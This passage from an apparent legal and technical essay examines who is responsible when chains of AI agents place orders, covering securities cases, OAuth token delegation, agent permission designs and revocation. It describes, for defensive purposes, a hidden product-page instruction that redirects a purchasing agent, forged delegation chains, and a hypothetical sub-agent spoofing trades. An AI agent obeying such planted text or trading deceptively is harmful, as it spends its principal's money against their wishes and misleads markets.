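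*Risley v. Uniswap* produced the opposite result. Uniswap is software for exchanging cryptocurrencies. Anyone can create a token and place it in a pool with a better-known one, and the software sets prices and completes trades automatically. A group of investors lost money on fraudulent tokens. Some creators waited for people to buy their token and then emptied the pool of everything valuable. The investors could not identify the creators, so they sued the company that developed Uniswap, its founder Hayden Adams, and several investment firms that backed it.

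Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed the case in August 2023. The investors had argued that the trades were illegal contracts because Uniswap had not registered as an exchange or broker. She distinguished Uniswap's general code, which could carry out lawful trades, from the fraudulent tokens, which other people had created. She compared holding the developers liable to holding a self-driving car's developer liable because someone used the car to rob a bank. The developers also had not sold the tokens, because they never owned them. The control-person claims failed along with the primary claims. In February 2025 the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the federal claims and sent the state-law claims back to her.

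The two cases differ partly in the defendants' power over the software, but mainly in who broke the law. In *Ooki*, the voters themselves broke it by running the business without registering. In *Risley*, strangers used the software to commit fraud. The orchestrator's developer might therefore cite *Risley* if a customer had told its product to spoof, but would have more difficulty if the product began spoofing without such an instruction. The comparison with a bank robber assumes a user who intends a crime, and the customer in the stock example may not have intended one.

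### Rules that do not ask who started the order

Some financial rules avoid these questions by making the firm closest to the market responsible for every order that passes through it. Before the SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010, some brokers let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them first. The rule requires a broker with access to an exchange to have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer over a preset credit limit. The controls must also block orders that appear to be duplicates or to have the wrong price or size. The broker generally has to keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, review them regularly, and have its chief executive certify them every year.

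The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, a large US trading firm. Knight's system for sending orders to exchanges still contained Power Peg, code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. In July 2012 a technician installing new software missed one of the system's eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. On the morning of August 1, orders that reached the missed server therefore activated the old code, which kept buying and selling after the orders were filled.

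In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight lost more than $460 million. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

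It is hard to say who started those 4 million trades. The customers had placed ordinary orders, the technician had missed a server, and an engineer had reused an old setting. The SEC found that Knight's controls were inadequate, which did not require it to choose among them or prove that anyone intended the trades. In October 2013 the firm paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

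If all four sub-agents traded through the shop's broker, the broker, unlike the orchestrator in the example, would have to count their orders together against the shop's credit limit. This would stop the extra $15,000 of purchases only if the limit was low enough, and a broker might well allow a shop to trade more than $20,000. The outside company's sub-agent could also have used another broker. The rule also does not compensate the investor. The SEC issued it under § 15 of the Exchange Act (not § 15 of the Securities Act), which *Hollinger* held does not give private claimants a right to sue.

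Article 26 of the European Union's Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires investment firms to report their trades to regulators. Each report must identify the person or computer algorithm within the firm that was responsible for the investment decision, and the one responsible for carrying out the trade. A firm gives each algorithm a code, which it must use consistently. When several people or algorithms contributed to carrying out a trade, the firm decides which was primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance.

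Naming an algorithm in a report does not make it liable, and the firm is still responsible for the trade. But it lets a regulator find every trade that a faulty program made without first working out who started the program. Requiring a single answer is also a weakness, because if an orchestrator chose the shares and a sub-agent chose when to buy, the report could show one algorithm for each role, but not the chain of instructions between them or the person who set up that chain. The report would show even less about the shop, because the rule covers decisions within investment firms. A broker that only carried out the shop's orders would report the shop as its client, and would not have to identify Dana's AI agent as the investment decision-maker.

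### Who answers for the sub-agents' trades?

As with the stock orders, the shop probably has to pay for all $20,000 of shares, but it may owe the investor nothing. Unlike the purchase contracts, the investor's fraud claim depends on whether anyone at the shop meant to deceive.

The investor should probably begin with the outside company. If its staff knew that the sub-agent was spoofing and left it running, the company may be a primary violator. The investor could then bring a § 20(a) claim against its chief executive or parent company. The shop is a poor candidate for control person because it was a customer for a few minutes and had no power over the outside company's management or policies. It also had no legal duty to supervise the outside company, whereas Titan had a legal duty to supervise Wilkowski and could cut off his access to the market.

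If the shop itself was reckless, it is the primary violator, and its controlling owner could be a control person. The orchestrator's developer is harder to hold liable under § 20(a), which requires power over a person. The developer may be able to change how every copy of its software behaves, but selling software to a shop does not give the developer power over the shop's management.

After leaving, Dana has no power over the shop or the outside company and so is not a control person. The result might be different if Dana had deliberately written an instruction to spoof before leaving. Dana would have had the necessary intent, and the investor could argue that the shop was Dana's control person when Dana wrote the instruction. The shop would reply that it had no power over Dana by the time the first false order reached the market. That argument would be unattractive coming from a business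 still running Dana's schedule, but § 20(a) does not specify when the control must exist.

An employer's liability for an employee's tort works differently:

| | Employer liability under the Restatement | § 20(a) in the Ninth Circuit | § 20(a) in the Second Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | An employee's tort within the scope of employment | A securities violation by any person under the defendant's control | The same |
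| **Must the claimant show that the defendant was at fault?** | No | No | Yes, culpable participation |
| **Does good supervision excuse the defendant?** | No | Yes, if the defendant proves good faith and no inducement | It can help to rebut the claim or support a good-faith defence |

Section 20(a) covers more violators than employer liability does, because the violator does not have to be an employee. It can cover a freelance trader, a subsidiary or an entire company. But it also allows a defence that employer liability does not. For the shop's owner, that defence would depend on how the shop had supervised its AI agent. Under the standard the Ninth Circuit applied to Titan, a written trading policy would not be enough. The owner would need to show that someone with the authority to stop the agent had reviewed its orders, including the cancelled ones. Nobody at the shop was doing that after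 Dana left.

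## Whose name do agent permission systems record?

The investor, the suppliers and the wholesaler would all need evidence of who was behind each order. Much of it would come from permission systems, software that engineers built to allow the right requests from programs and block the wrong ones. When a sub-agent sends an order, the supplier's computer checks the sub-agent's permission and may log the names attached to it. A logged name can help a court, but it may belong to a program or to someone who knew nothing about the order.

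### What an access token is

An access token is data that a program presents to a service to show that it may use that service. It works somewhat like a hotel key card. The receptionist checks a guest's identity and issues a card that lets anyone holding it open one room until the end of the stay. Similarly, a user logs in to an authorisation server, which issues a token that gives a program limited access to certain services for a limited time. The program never learns the user's password.

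Many online services use a standard called OAuth 2.0 for this. OAuth tokens often use a format called JSON Web Token, a list of labelled statements that the authorisation server signs so that a service can detect any later change. Engineers call these statements "claims". Common ones are:

- `iss`, the server that issued the token
- `aud`, the service that should accept it
- `exp`, the time when it expires
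- `scope`, the kinds of action it permits, such as placing orders
- `sub`, short for "subject", the person or program that the token is about

Dana's AI agent could get a token in two ways. Dana could log in and approve the agent's access, in which case the token's subject would normally be Dana. Or the agent could log in with its own secret, which OAuth calls the client credentials grant, and the subject would normally be the agent. The same order could therefore reach a supplier under either name, depending on how someone had configured the software.

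### Exchanging one token for another

A token that works at one service often does not work at the next, so a program that passes a task along needs a way to get another token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, sets out a standard method. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it in 2020.

Under this method, a program sends the authorisation server a "subject token", which identifies the party it is acting for. It can also send an "actor token", which identifies the acting party. The server checks the request and, if its policies allow, issues a new token.

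The new token can express either delegation or impersonation. A delegation token names both Dana and the orchestrator, so a supplier can see that the orchestrator is acting for Dana. An impersonation token names only Dana, so the supplier cannot tell the orchestrator from Dana. Delegation requires an actor token, which is optional in the request. Even when a program sends one, the server decides whether to name both parties. A token that names only Dana could therefore come from Dana directly or from a program several steps away.

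Suppose that every server does name both parties. Dana approved the agent's access before leaving, and the agent kept a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential for obtaining new access tokens when the user is absent. The token for the fourth order could then develop as follows:

1. At 02:00 the orchestrator uses the refresh token to get an access token. Its `sub` is Dana.
2. The orchestrator exchanges that token, along with one identifying itself, for a token that works at the outside company. The `sub` is still Dana, and a new claim, `act` (for "actor"), names the orchestrator.
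3. The outside company's sub-agent receives this token and exchanges it for one that works at the wholesaler. Now `act` names the sub-agent, and a second `act` nested inside it names the orchestrator.
4. The sub-agent leaves the payment to another of its company's programs, which makes a further exchange and becomes the current actor. The sub-agent and the orchestrator each move one level deeper.

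Without its other claims, the final token looks like this:

```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-program",
    "act": {
      "sub": "outside-sub-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "shop-orchestrator" }
    }
  }
}
```

The token nests the actors, with the current one outermost and the earliest innermost. Dana is listed first, as the subject, despite having left the shop. Neither company appears in this part of the token, although the `iss` claim might identify one of them. The other three orders have their own tokens, each with Dana as the subject and the orchestrator as an earlier actor. A supplier could not tell from one token that the other three exist.

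Cancelling Dana's access might not stop an order already in progress. Jones and colleagues describe each exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If the sub-agent used Dana's token to obtain a new one at 02:04 and the shop cancelled Dana's token at 02:05, the new token could keep working until it expired, unless the servers had an additional way to pass on the cancellation. The new tokens in the standard's examples last for one minute and one hour.

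### Earlier actors are "informational only"

Under the standard, a service deciding whether to accept a request may consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor; earlier actors are "informational only". The wholesaler could therefore refuse the payment because it distrusted Dana or the payment program, but not because it distrusted the shop's orchestrator, which the token lists only as an earlier actor.

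This is a sensible rule for access, because the older entries are the weakest evidence in the token. The signature covers all of them, but only the last server signs, and it may have copied the older names without checking them.

A lawyer tracing responsibility often cares more about earlier links in the chain. The outcome in *Hossfeld* depended on an earlier link, where one telemarketing firm had hired another without permission. In the stock example, the most important event was the orchestrator's decision to turn one order into four, two steps before the payment.

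Another claim in the standard, `may_act`, comes closer to the legal question because it identifies a party that has permission to act for the subject. If Dana's token listed only the orchestrator there, the authorisation server could use the claim to stop the outside company's sub-agent from acting for Dana. This resembles the Seventh Circuit's requirement of "appointing authority at each level", but the claim is optional, so a chain can be valid under RFC 8693 without any evidence that Dana or the shop agreed to the later links.

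### When no person started the task

The token above begins with Dana because the agent was still using permission Dana had given. A company can avoid relying on an employee's account by giving the agent its own login. The system's designers then have to decide what to record in place of the user's name.

Successive versions of *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) differ on whose name to record. The proposal, by Ashay Raut of Amazon, is an individual draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and not an agreed standard. Transaction tokens follow a single transaction through one company's internal systems and expire quickly, after five minutes in the draft's example. A central service issues the first token and replaces it when another agent takes over. The draft adds information about agents to these tokens, so a database could apply stricter rules to a request from a chain of agents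 than to the same request from a person.

The January 2026 version added a field called `principal`. Its abstract defines the principal as the human or system "that initiated the agent's action", but its introduction says the principal is the one "on whose behalf the actor operates". These are the same person when a user types a request, but they can differ when an event starts the agent, since one person may trigger an agent that works for somebody else. The draft made the field optional for autonomous agents, so the shop's nightly orders might have had no principal on record.

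Raut still used the `principal` field on 4 April 2026, but the Raut draft of 11 April had replaced it with `sub`. Later versions also changed what happens when a schedule or an event starts the task:

| Version | Field for the party behind the task | What it contains if a schedule or event started the task |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | `principal` | Possibly nothing |
| Mid-April 2026 | `sub` | Normally the agent, which `act` also names |
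| May 2026 | `sub` | Normally the agent. There is no `act`, but a new field, `originator`, also names the agent |
| October 2026 | `sub` | The same as in May, with an optional session identifier added to `originator` |

In the mid-April version, when an agent logged in with its own credentials, Raut made it both the subject and the actor of the token, which implied that the agent had delegated the task to itself. Raut removed `act` from these tokens in May because nobody delegates anything in such a login. The `originator` field preserves the start of the chain.

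In the newest version, from October, Raut defines the originating agent as the one whose request led the service to issue the first transaction token. This definition of starting a task is so narrow that even if Dana had typed the request that night, the agent would have been the originator and Dana would have appeared only as the subject. When a timer starts the work, the subject and the originator are normally the same piece of software.

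For the shop's order, the first token would therefore normally name the orchestrator as the subject, the originator and the "proximate agent", meaning the agent whose request produced the current token. If one of the shop's own sub-agents then took over, the service would issue a replacement token that named the sub-agent as the proximate agent and raised the count of agents in the chain from one to two. The service could not change the subject or the originator. Neither token would name Dana, Dana's successor or the shop's managers.

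This record is more accurate in one respect than a GitHub schedule that runs under a former employee's name, because it does not imply that Dana did anything that night. But a supplier who needs to find a responsible person has to look elsewhere. The draft recommends that companies keep a register of their agents with at least each agent's identifier and a readable name, but this minimum does not include a human owner. A shop could follow the recommendation fully and still have no record linking its orchestrator to an employee.

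The central service's log would be more useful for finding out what happened. Raut recommends that it record the time of each request, the agent that made it, the transaction's identifier and the number of agents so far. If the sub-agents all obtained replacement tokens under the same transaction, an investigator could see one initial token followed by several replacements, each with a count of two, which would reveal the split that no individual token shows. The draft's earlier April version also let the token list previous agents, but in the October version the token includes only the first and latest agents, and those in between are left to the log.

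However, keeping this log is recommended but not required, and the log has gaps. If an agent passes on its token without asking for a replacement, the service records nothing and the count is too low. Each company runs its own service, so the shop's log would not show what happened inside the outside company's systems after the fourth sub-agent received its work.

The October draft makes it harder for an AI agent to misrepresent where its task came from. Separate software must handle the tokens, and the AI model cannot see them or request an exchange. A malicious message might persuade the model to order the wrong goods, but it should not be able to change the identity attached to the order.

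### Can a valid token contain a false history?

In 2026, a contributor to the IETF's OAuth mailing list warned that if a program joined pieces of two unrelated delegation chains, a properly signed token could describe a chain that never happened.

Suppose the outside company also buys flowers for a florist, and an attacker has taken over one of the company's programs. The program holds a subject token from Dana's order and an actor token for an agent that works only on the florist's orders. It sends both to the authorisation server. RFC 8693 requires the server to check each token, but not to check that they came from the same job. The server could therefore issue a valid token that identifies the florist's agent as acting for Dana.

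The `may_act` claim offers some protection by limiting who can act for Dana. But if the florist's agent also had permission to act for the shop on other occasions, the claim would not show that the agent's credential came from the wrong job. The standard does not require a server to refuse this combination, but a careful server could refuse it under its own rules, so a system that uses the standard does not necessarily have this weakness.

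After more exchanges, the florist's agent would be one of the earlier actors in the token. Services are supposed to ignore earlier actors when deciding on access, but an auditor or a court would probably consider them and might question a company that had nothing to do with the order. The program that joined the two chains might not appear in the token at all.

### Labels, signatures and receipts

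Several drafts from 2026 would make these histories more informative or harder to falsify. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that `sub` can name a person, an AI agent or an ordinary program, with no standard way to tell them apart. The draft adds a label such as "user", "service" or "ai_agent", so a supplier could at least see that the subject of the nightly order was an AI agent and that no person had been named.

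The draft also requires each actor's entry to identify the naming system it uses, since "buyer-4" could be one agent at the shop and another at the outside company. It bars services from treating the registered application as the actor, because several agents can share one registration. If the orchestrator's developer registered a single application for all its customers' sub-agents, the application's name would not show which sub-agent had placed an order.

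Every server must also set a maximum chain length and reject any request that would add an actor beyond it. The server may not quietly remove an older actor to make room, which protects the beginning of the chain. McGuinness recommends that systems working across several companies handle at least four actors, just enough for a chain from an orchestrator through two sub-agents to a tool.

None of this confirms that the earlier actors took part, because a server that copies their names is relying on the server before it. Two companion drafts address this gap. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (IETF, 2026) adds signed receipts that record which server added each actor. *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026) has each actor sign for its own part in the chain and for the destination it approved.

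*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2026), a draft by Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues at companies including Oracle and JPMorgan Chase, combines several of these ideas. A server gives each chain an identifier when the work starts, and later servers must preserve it. In the draft's "declared" options, other parties trust the servers to report the chain correctly. In its "verified" options, each actor also signs a proof of its step, and the token contains a running cryptographic summary that ties each step to those before it. To place the florist's agent in Dana's chain, an attacker would then need that agent's signing key as well as its token.

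The draft adds an actor to the chain only when that actor passes work on, so the last agent to receive a task may not appear, even if it caused the harm. A recipient can help fill this gap by signing an optional acknowledgement that it "accepted responsibility" for a particular step. If the outside company's sub-agent signed one, the company would find it difficult to deny that it had received the shop's task. The acknowledgement might also look like the agreement that makes someone a legal agent, but an automatic signature on a message shows much less than an agreement to work under the shop's control.

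A signed history can also be hard for an outsider to see. Companies may not want customers to know which suppliers they use, so Prasad and colleagues let them disclose the whole chain, part of it, or only the current actor. The wholesaler with the corrupted records might see only the payment program's name. The wholesaler would then have to persuade the companies to release the rest, or a court to order them to.

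Parallel work remains a problem for all of these designs. McGuinness allows one line of actors per token, so an orchestrator that launches four sub-agents produces four separate histories. Prasad and colleagues provide no method for finding the other sub-agents launched alongside a given one. An investigator could search for other tokens with the same chain identifier, but would first need to know which companies to ask. The shop is complaining about the total of the four orders, which no single history contains.

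### Must the first name be a person's?

RFC 8693 does not require a human subject, and in Raut's recent versions the subject of a scheduled task is normally the agent. McGuinness describes the subject as the party that gave the original authorisation, which can be a person or another service. The draft's labels show this difference but do not require a human name.

Other designs start with a person. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes that a user give an agent a delegation token that identifies them both and limits what the agent may do, so there is always a human to contact. For a nightly schedule, though, that human would be Dana for as long as the delegation remained valid. The record would correctly show that Dana had delegated the task, but a reader could easily infer that Dana had also chosen that night's orders.

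Microsoft Entra Agent ID is a service that companies use to manage their AI agents' identities. An agent helping a signed-in user can receive a token in the user's name, while one working unattended can receive a token in its own name. Separately from the token, the company records a sponsor for the agent, a person or group responsible for decisions about its purpose and access. If a sponsor leaves, Entra can transfer the role to the sponsor's manager. At the shop, that would have given the suppliers a current employee to call. The employee might have known no more about the four orders than anyone else, but would have had a reason to review the schedule when Dana left.

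The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools, uses OAuth when a tool's server requires permission. Under its November 2025 version, an agent's software normally obtains a token on behalf of whoever controls the data or service. An extension lets a program log in with its own credentials instead, so the first name recorded can be a program's. The protocol also forbids a tool's server from passing the token it receives on to another service. This prevents the token from being used where its issuer didn't intend, but the other service may receive only the tool server's name unless the two use something like nested `act` claims.

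Requiring a human name can make the person on record the easiest one to blame, like the safety driver in the Uber crash. A company could reduce this risk by naming itself as the subject of the token and keeping the responsible employee's name in a register that it updates when people leave. Suppliers would then know whose money the agent was spending, and the shop would know whom to call if something went wrong at 02:00.

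### What a valid token proves

A supplier checks a token's signature, issuer, intended service and expiry time. If all four are valid, these checks show that a particular authorisation server issued this exact token for this service and that it has not expired. The supplier also has some reason to believe that the server checked the credentials of the subject and the current actor.

A token may not prove who sent the request. Most of the tokens in RFC 8693's examples are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, like a hotel key card. Some systems link a token to a secret cryptographic key and make the sender prove that it has the key, so a thief who copied only the token could not use it.

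The token also doesn't prove that the subject wanted the order. The fourth order's token could be fully valid even if Dana had never heard of the outside company. McGuinness lets each company decide whether a particular agent may act for a particular person, and the signature cannot show that the company decided wisely.

Legal responsibility depends on facts that are mostly missing from the token, such as what the shop had told its buyer, who was careless with the wholesaler's records and who had power over a violator. Under UETA, an order can be the shop's act even if the token names only the orchestrator. A token might help to prove some of these facts, but the shop could win or lose with the same token in evidence.

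A token may be strongest as evidence against the company that issued it. If the shop's own authorisation server issues a token permitting the holder to place orders, a supplier can argue that the shop itself presented the holder as its buyer. This would be better evidence of apparent authority than the company email address in *CSX Transportation*, because the shop's server attached a specific permission to the token. If the server was still issuing tokens in Dana's name months after Dana left, the shop would have difficulty arguing that the supplier should have known Dana's authority had ended. The same token would be weak evidence against Dana, who approved a connection while working for the shop and could not switch it off after leaving.

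## What authority passes to an agent that another agent launches?

A token can show that the outside company's sub-agent was acting for Dana when it placed the fourth order, but not why it had $5,000 to spend. That depends on how the orchestrator's software hands out permissions. There are three main designs:

- The sub-agent takes over all the permissions of its parent, the agent that launched it.
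- The sub-agent receives a narrower set, such as permission to read the stock list but not to order anything.
- The sub-agent has an identity of its own, with permissions that someone granted to it separately.

Passing on all of the parent agent's permissions is easiest, because nobody has to predict what the sub-agent will need, but a misled sub-agent can then do as much damage as its parent could. Passing on fewer permissions limits the damage if someone chooses them well. Giving each sub-agent its own identity makes it clearer which agent acted and lets an administrator switch off one agent without affecting the rest, but it also creates more accounts to manage, some for sub-agents that exist for only a few minutes.

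### Who approves a sub-agent's actions?

Claude Code combines the first two designs. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that a sub-agent starts with most of its parent's tools and with its parent's permission mode, which determines when the software must ask a person before acting. The user can narrow the tools, for example by letting a sub-agent read files but not change them. The user can also choose a different permission mode for a sub-agent, but if the main agent runs in a mode that skips approval prompts, every sub-agent does too, whatever the user chose. Anthropic warns that sub-agents may behave in less constrained ways than the main agent, and that this mode gives them full access to the system.

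In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, each sub-agent similarly inherits the user's sandbox policy, which limits what the agent can reach on the computer, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. A user can define a type of sub-agent with tighter limits, but sandbox and approval choices the user makes during a session override those limits. According to OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a test version of the company's developer interface gives sub-agents the same tools as the request that launched them.

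When a sub-agent needs approval, Claude Code and Codex both ask the user, not the parent agent. Claude Code names the sub-agent making the request, and Codex labels the request with its source. If a Claude Code user grants a lasting approval, such as one for the rest of the session, it also applies to the main agent and all the other sub-agents.

If Codex needs a new approval and cannot reach anyone, the action fails and the parent agent receives the error. Claude Code has a mode that refuses any action that would otherwise need an approval prompt. These safeguards might not have helped the shop at 02:00, because each of the four orders was within the $5,000 limit and might not have needed a new approval.

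The products also differ in whether the user must agree to the launch. Claude Code launches a sub-agent when a task matches that sub-agent's description. Codex originally did so only when the user asked, but *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a newer "proactive" mode in which it can launch sub-agents unprompted. Choosing that mode resembles the general consent that lets a legal agent appoint subagents under § 3.15 of the Restatement. The older setting requires the user's consent for each request, and instructions stored with the code do not count as that consent.

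Microsoft Entra Agent ID uses the third design when it gives an unattended agent its own identity. The agent then relies on permissions that someone at the company granted in advance, so nobody has to be present to approve an order. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) also argues for separate identities, so that an agent never passes for its user. In that paper's design, the agent still needs a delegation from a person before it can do anything.

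### Four valid permissions and a $20,000 bill

Under attenuation, a sub-agent may do only what its parent may do. Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, would let an agent pass on all the authority it holds, but no more. Tomašev and colleagues would let it pass on only what the sub-agent needs for its part of the task. They would also limit which permissions an agent may hand out, because an agent that is good at buying stock may be bad at judging which other agents to trust.

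This rule works well for permissions that don't run out with use. If four sub-agents may read the stock list, they can learn no more from it than their parent could. The rule works less well for spending, because if each of n sub-agents may spend up to a limit L, together they can spend n × L without any of them exceeding the limit. The shop's four orders reached $20,000 this way.

More layers make this worse. Claude Code allows three layers of sub-agents by default and sets no limit on the total number in a session, though only 20 can normally run at once. If an orchestrator with the same settings launched four sub-agents and each of those launched four more, the 20 sub-agents (4 + 16) could together spend $100,000 without any one exceeding $5,000. Codex allows only one layer by default, partly because deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction into repeated launches.

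The orchestrator could instead split the money and give each sub-agent $1,250. Total spending would then stay within the limit even if the sub-agents never communicated, but none of them could place a $3,000 order, even if the other three had spent nothing. A shared budget avoids this problem by deducting orders from one balance, but it would not count an order that the outside company's sub-agent placed through its own account.

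A shared budget can also fail if two sub-agents check it at the same moment. Both see $5,000 available and each places a $5,000 order, so the shop owes $10,000. *Provable Authority*, a white paper from the identity and payments company ChainIT (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), proposes reserving the money before each order goes out. The system checks the balance and sets the money aside in a single step that no other request can interrupt. The first sub-agent would reserve the full $5,000, and the other three would find nothing left.

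*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes a system that tracks budgets and past actions throughout a session. Its guarantees assume that it decides on requests one at a time, which avoids the same problem. According to Vaughan, Codex also has a shared budget for its sub-agents, but that budget is measured in tokens, meaning the units of text that a model processes, so it would limit the shop's computing bill but not its grocery bill.

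Bucci and colleagues point out that permissions can also combine within a single agent. Suppose one person lets the agent add new suppliers to the shop's records, and another lets it pay any supplier in those records. Each permission seems reasonable, but an agent with both can pay anyone. Businesses usually avoid this by giving the two jobs to different employees. An agent that collects permissions from several people could undo that separation unless the software checks the permissions together.

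### Signing for purchases in advance

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets a user approve purchases in advance for an agent to make while the user is absent. The user signs an "intent mandate" listing what the agent may buy and on what conditions, such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The agent can later use the mandate as evidence of the user's permission.

If Dana had signed such a mandate, the suppliers could have seen the $5,000 limit, which an ordinary order would not have shown. But if the agent had shown the same mandate to four suppliers, each might have found it valid, because the signature proves that Dana agreed to the terms but not that the money is still unspent.

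Blackburn and colleagues combine advance permission with the reserved budget. Their record of the agent's authority lists who granted it, its purpose, the permitted suppliers, the limits per purchase and in total, the dates, and whether the agent may pass the authority on. For each purchase, the system issues a single-use credential for that exact transaction, so the credential would not work if a sub-agent changed the amount or the payee. An order to a new supplier would need a person's approval, with a biometric check, so the outside company's sub-agent might have had to wait until morning.

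The system also checks whether the authority is still valid at the time of purchase. Once the shop recorded that Dana no longer had authority to buy, the system could refuse that night's orders even though Dana's original grant was genuine. The white paper treats a schedule as a way for an organisation to start a transaction, not as a party with its own authority. On that view, the organisation behind Dana's schedule is the shop.

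The paper describes an architecture but does not report how well it works in practice. The architecture also relies on the organisation to keep its records of authority up to date. A shop that forgot to reassign Dana's schedule may also have forgotten to update its record of who can spend its money.

### The confused deputy

A sub-agent can stay within every limit and still spend the shop's money for somebody else's benefit. Security researchers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone without authority gets it to misuse its own authority. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 using the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory that also held the billing file. A user without access to that file told the compiler to save some output to it, and the compiler overwrote the billing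 records.

An AI agent can be confused by ordinary text. Suppose a supplier hides an instruction on its product page for purchasing agents to order 40 cases of a sauce that nobody buys. The supplier has no right to spend the shop's money, but the sub-agent reading the page does. If the order costs less than $5,000, it would satisfy both attenuation and the shared budget. Bucci and colleagues describe this as a valid authority used for an invalid action.

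Narrow permissions can limit the harm. In an example from Ibrahim and Li, an employee's planning agent asks one sub-agent to read a design document and another to change the code. The document contains a hidden instruction to publish the company's code. The instruction may influence the sub-agent that reads it, but the system refuses any attempt to publish the code because that sub-agent has no access to it. The shop could similarly let one sub-agent read product pages and another place orders.

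The two sub-agents still have to communicate. If the reader tells the buyer that the shop urgently needs 40 cases of sauce, the buyer may order them. A person could approve each purchase, but Bucci and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests tend to grant broad permission to stop the interruptions. Tomašev and colleagues would reserve human approval for high-stakes actions and grant the permissions for those actions only when the agent needs them.

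### What happens below a broken link?

If an agent starts to misbehave, someone has to withdraw its permissions and those of the agents below it. Tomašev and colleagues propose a system that would automatically cancel the active tokens throughout the delegation chain when monitoring software flagged suspicious behaviour. This is hard to do with tokens that keep working after the token they came from is no longer valid.

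Ibrahim and Li instead keep a live graph of the people, agents and resources involved, with links that record who has delegated to whom. The system consults the graph each time an agent tries to act, and allows the action only if three conditions hold:

1. A human has permission to do the same thing.
2. An unbroken chain of valid delegations runs from that human to the agent.
3. The agent has an active session in the part of the organisation to which the resource belongs.

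If someone removes a link, every agent that depended on it fails its next check. Ibrahim and Li proved that, under stated assumptions, no agent can gain access without meeting all three conditions. They also tested the system's speed on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest test, with about 786,000 relationships, a typical check took less than 7 milliseconds. The average check took about 2.2 times as long as without the agent rules, because a few checks were much slower.

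In this design, closing Dana's access to the shop's purchasing system would stop the nightly orders, because the chain would no longer begin with a permitted human. Under agency law, by contrast, the freelance buyer Lee kept the authority to buy after Dana left. Stopping the orders is safer if everyone has forgotten the schedule, but a shop that still depended on it would run out of stock until a successor delegated the task again.

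The design would not have prevented the original overspending, since none of its three conditions checks the agents' combined spending. While Dana was still employed, all four sub-agents could have traced a valid chain back to Dana. The design also works only if every action passes through the checking system, which Ibrahim and Li assume runs in one central, trusted place. The shop could not count on the outside company to send its sub-agent's actions through that system.

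Zhou and Zhang describe another system in which an agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain still authorises it, so breaking one link does not always cut off everything below it. If two of the shop's sub-agents shared a payment program, the shop could cut off the first sub-agent and the program would still work for the second. This helps when only one sub-agent is faulty, but an administrator who wants to stop the payment program has to find every chain that leads to it.

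Withdrawing permission also doesn't undo work already in progress. Zhou and Zhang note that a sub-agent can carry on after its parent changes the plan, and that an agent may repeat an action because it doesn't know whether the first attempt succeeded. Bucci and colleagues add that a request can always take effect before its cancellation does. If the order reaches the supplier first, the shop may have a binding contract by the time the cancellation takes effect.

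Revoking a legal agent's authority requires notice to the agent, but in Ibrahim and Li's design a withdrawal takes effect when the graph changes, even if the AI agent does not know. This helps the shop, which does not have to find and inform every sub-agent. However, the supplier cannot see the graph, and may still be able to rely on apparent authority.

### Whose instructions does a launched model follow?

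A sub-agent's permissions limit what it can do, while its instructions affect what it tries to do. In Claude Code, a new sub-agent does not normally see the user's conversation with the main agent. It works from the main agent's summary of the task. If the shop's orchestrator worked this way and left Dana's $5,000 limit out of its summary, its sub-agents could follow their instructions perfectly without knowing about the limit.

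*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have, and Anthropic trains Claude partly on it. It uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and users. This is broader than the legal meaning because it depends on a party's role in the conversation, whether or not the party is human. When Claude directs another agent, it has the role of an operator or user for that agent, so a Claude sub-agent should treat its orchestrator as a principal.

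A launched agent does not gain authority over the agent that launched it. Under the constitution, Claude should treat instructions from an agent that is not a principal as information to consider, not as orders, just as it should with instructions in documents and search results. If an agent relays an approval that it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone gave the approval.

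Claude Code supports this rule with software. Anthropic explains that a sub-agent's report reaches the main agent under a header stating that any instructions or approvals in it are the sub-agent's own words and carry no authority from the user. The software also scans the report for text that imitates system messages or mentions permission settings, and marks that text without determining whether it is malicious. If the main agent acts on the report, its actions still have to pass the usual permission checks.

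OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this ranking the "Chain of Command". In the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's own rules came first, followed by the developer's instructions and then the user's. Text from a tool had no authority by default. If a sub-agent's report arrives as tool output, the parent should therefore treat it as information, much as Claude should. The authority of an orchestrator's message to a sub-agent would depend on whether the software delivered it as a developer's instruction, a user's request or tool output.

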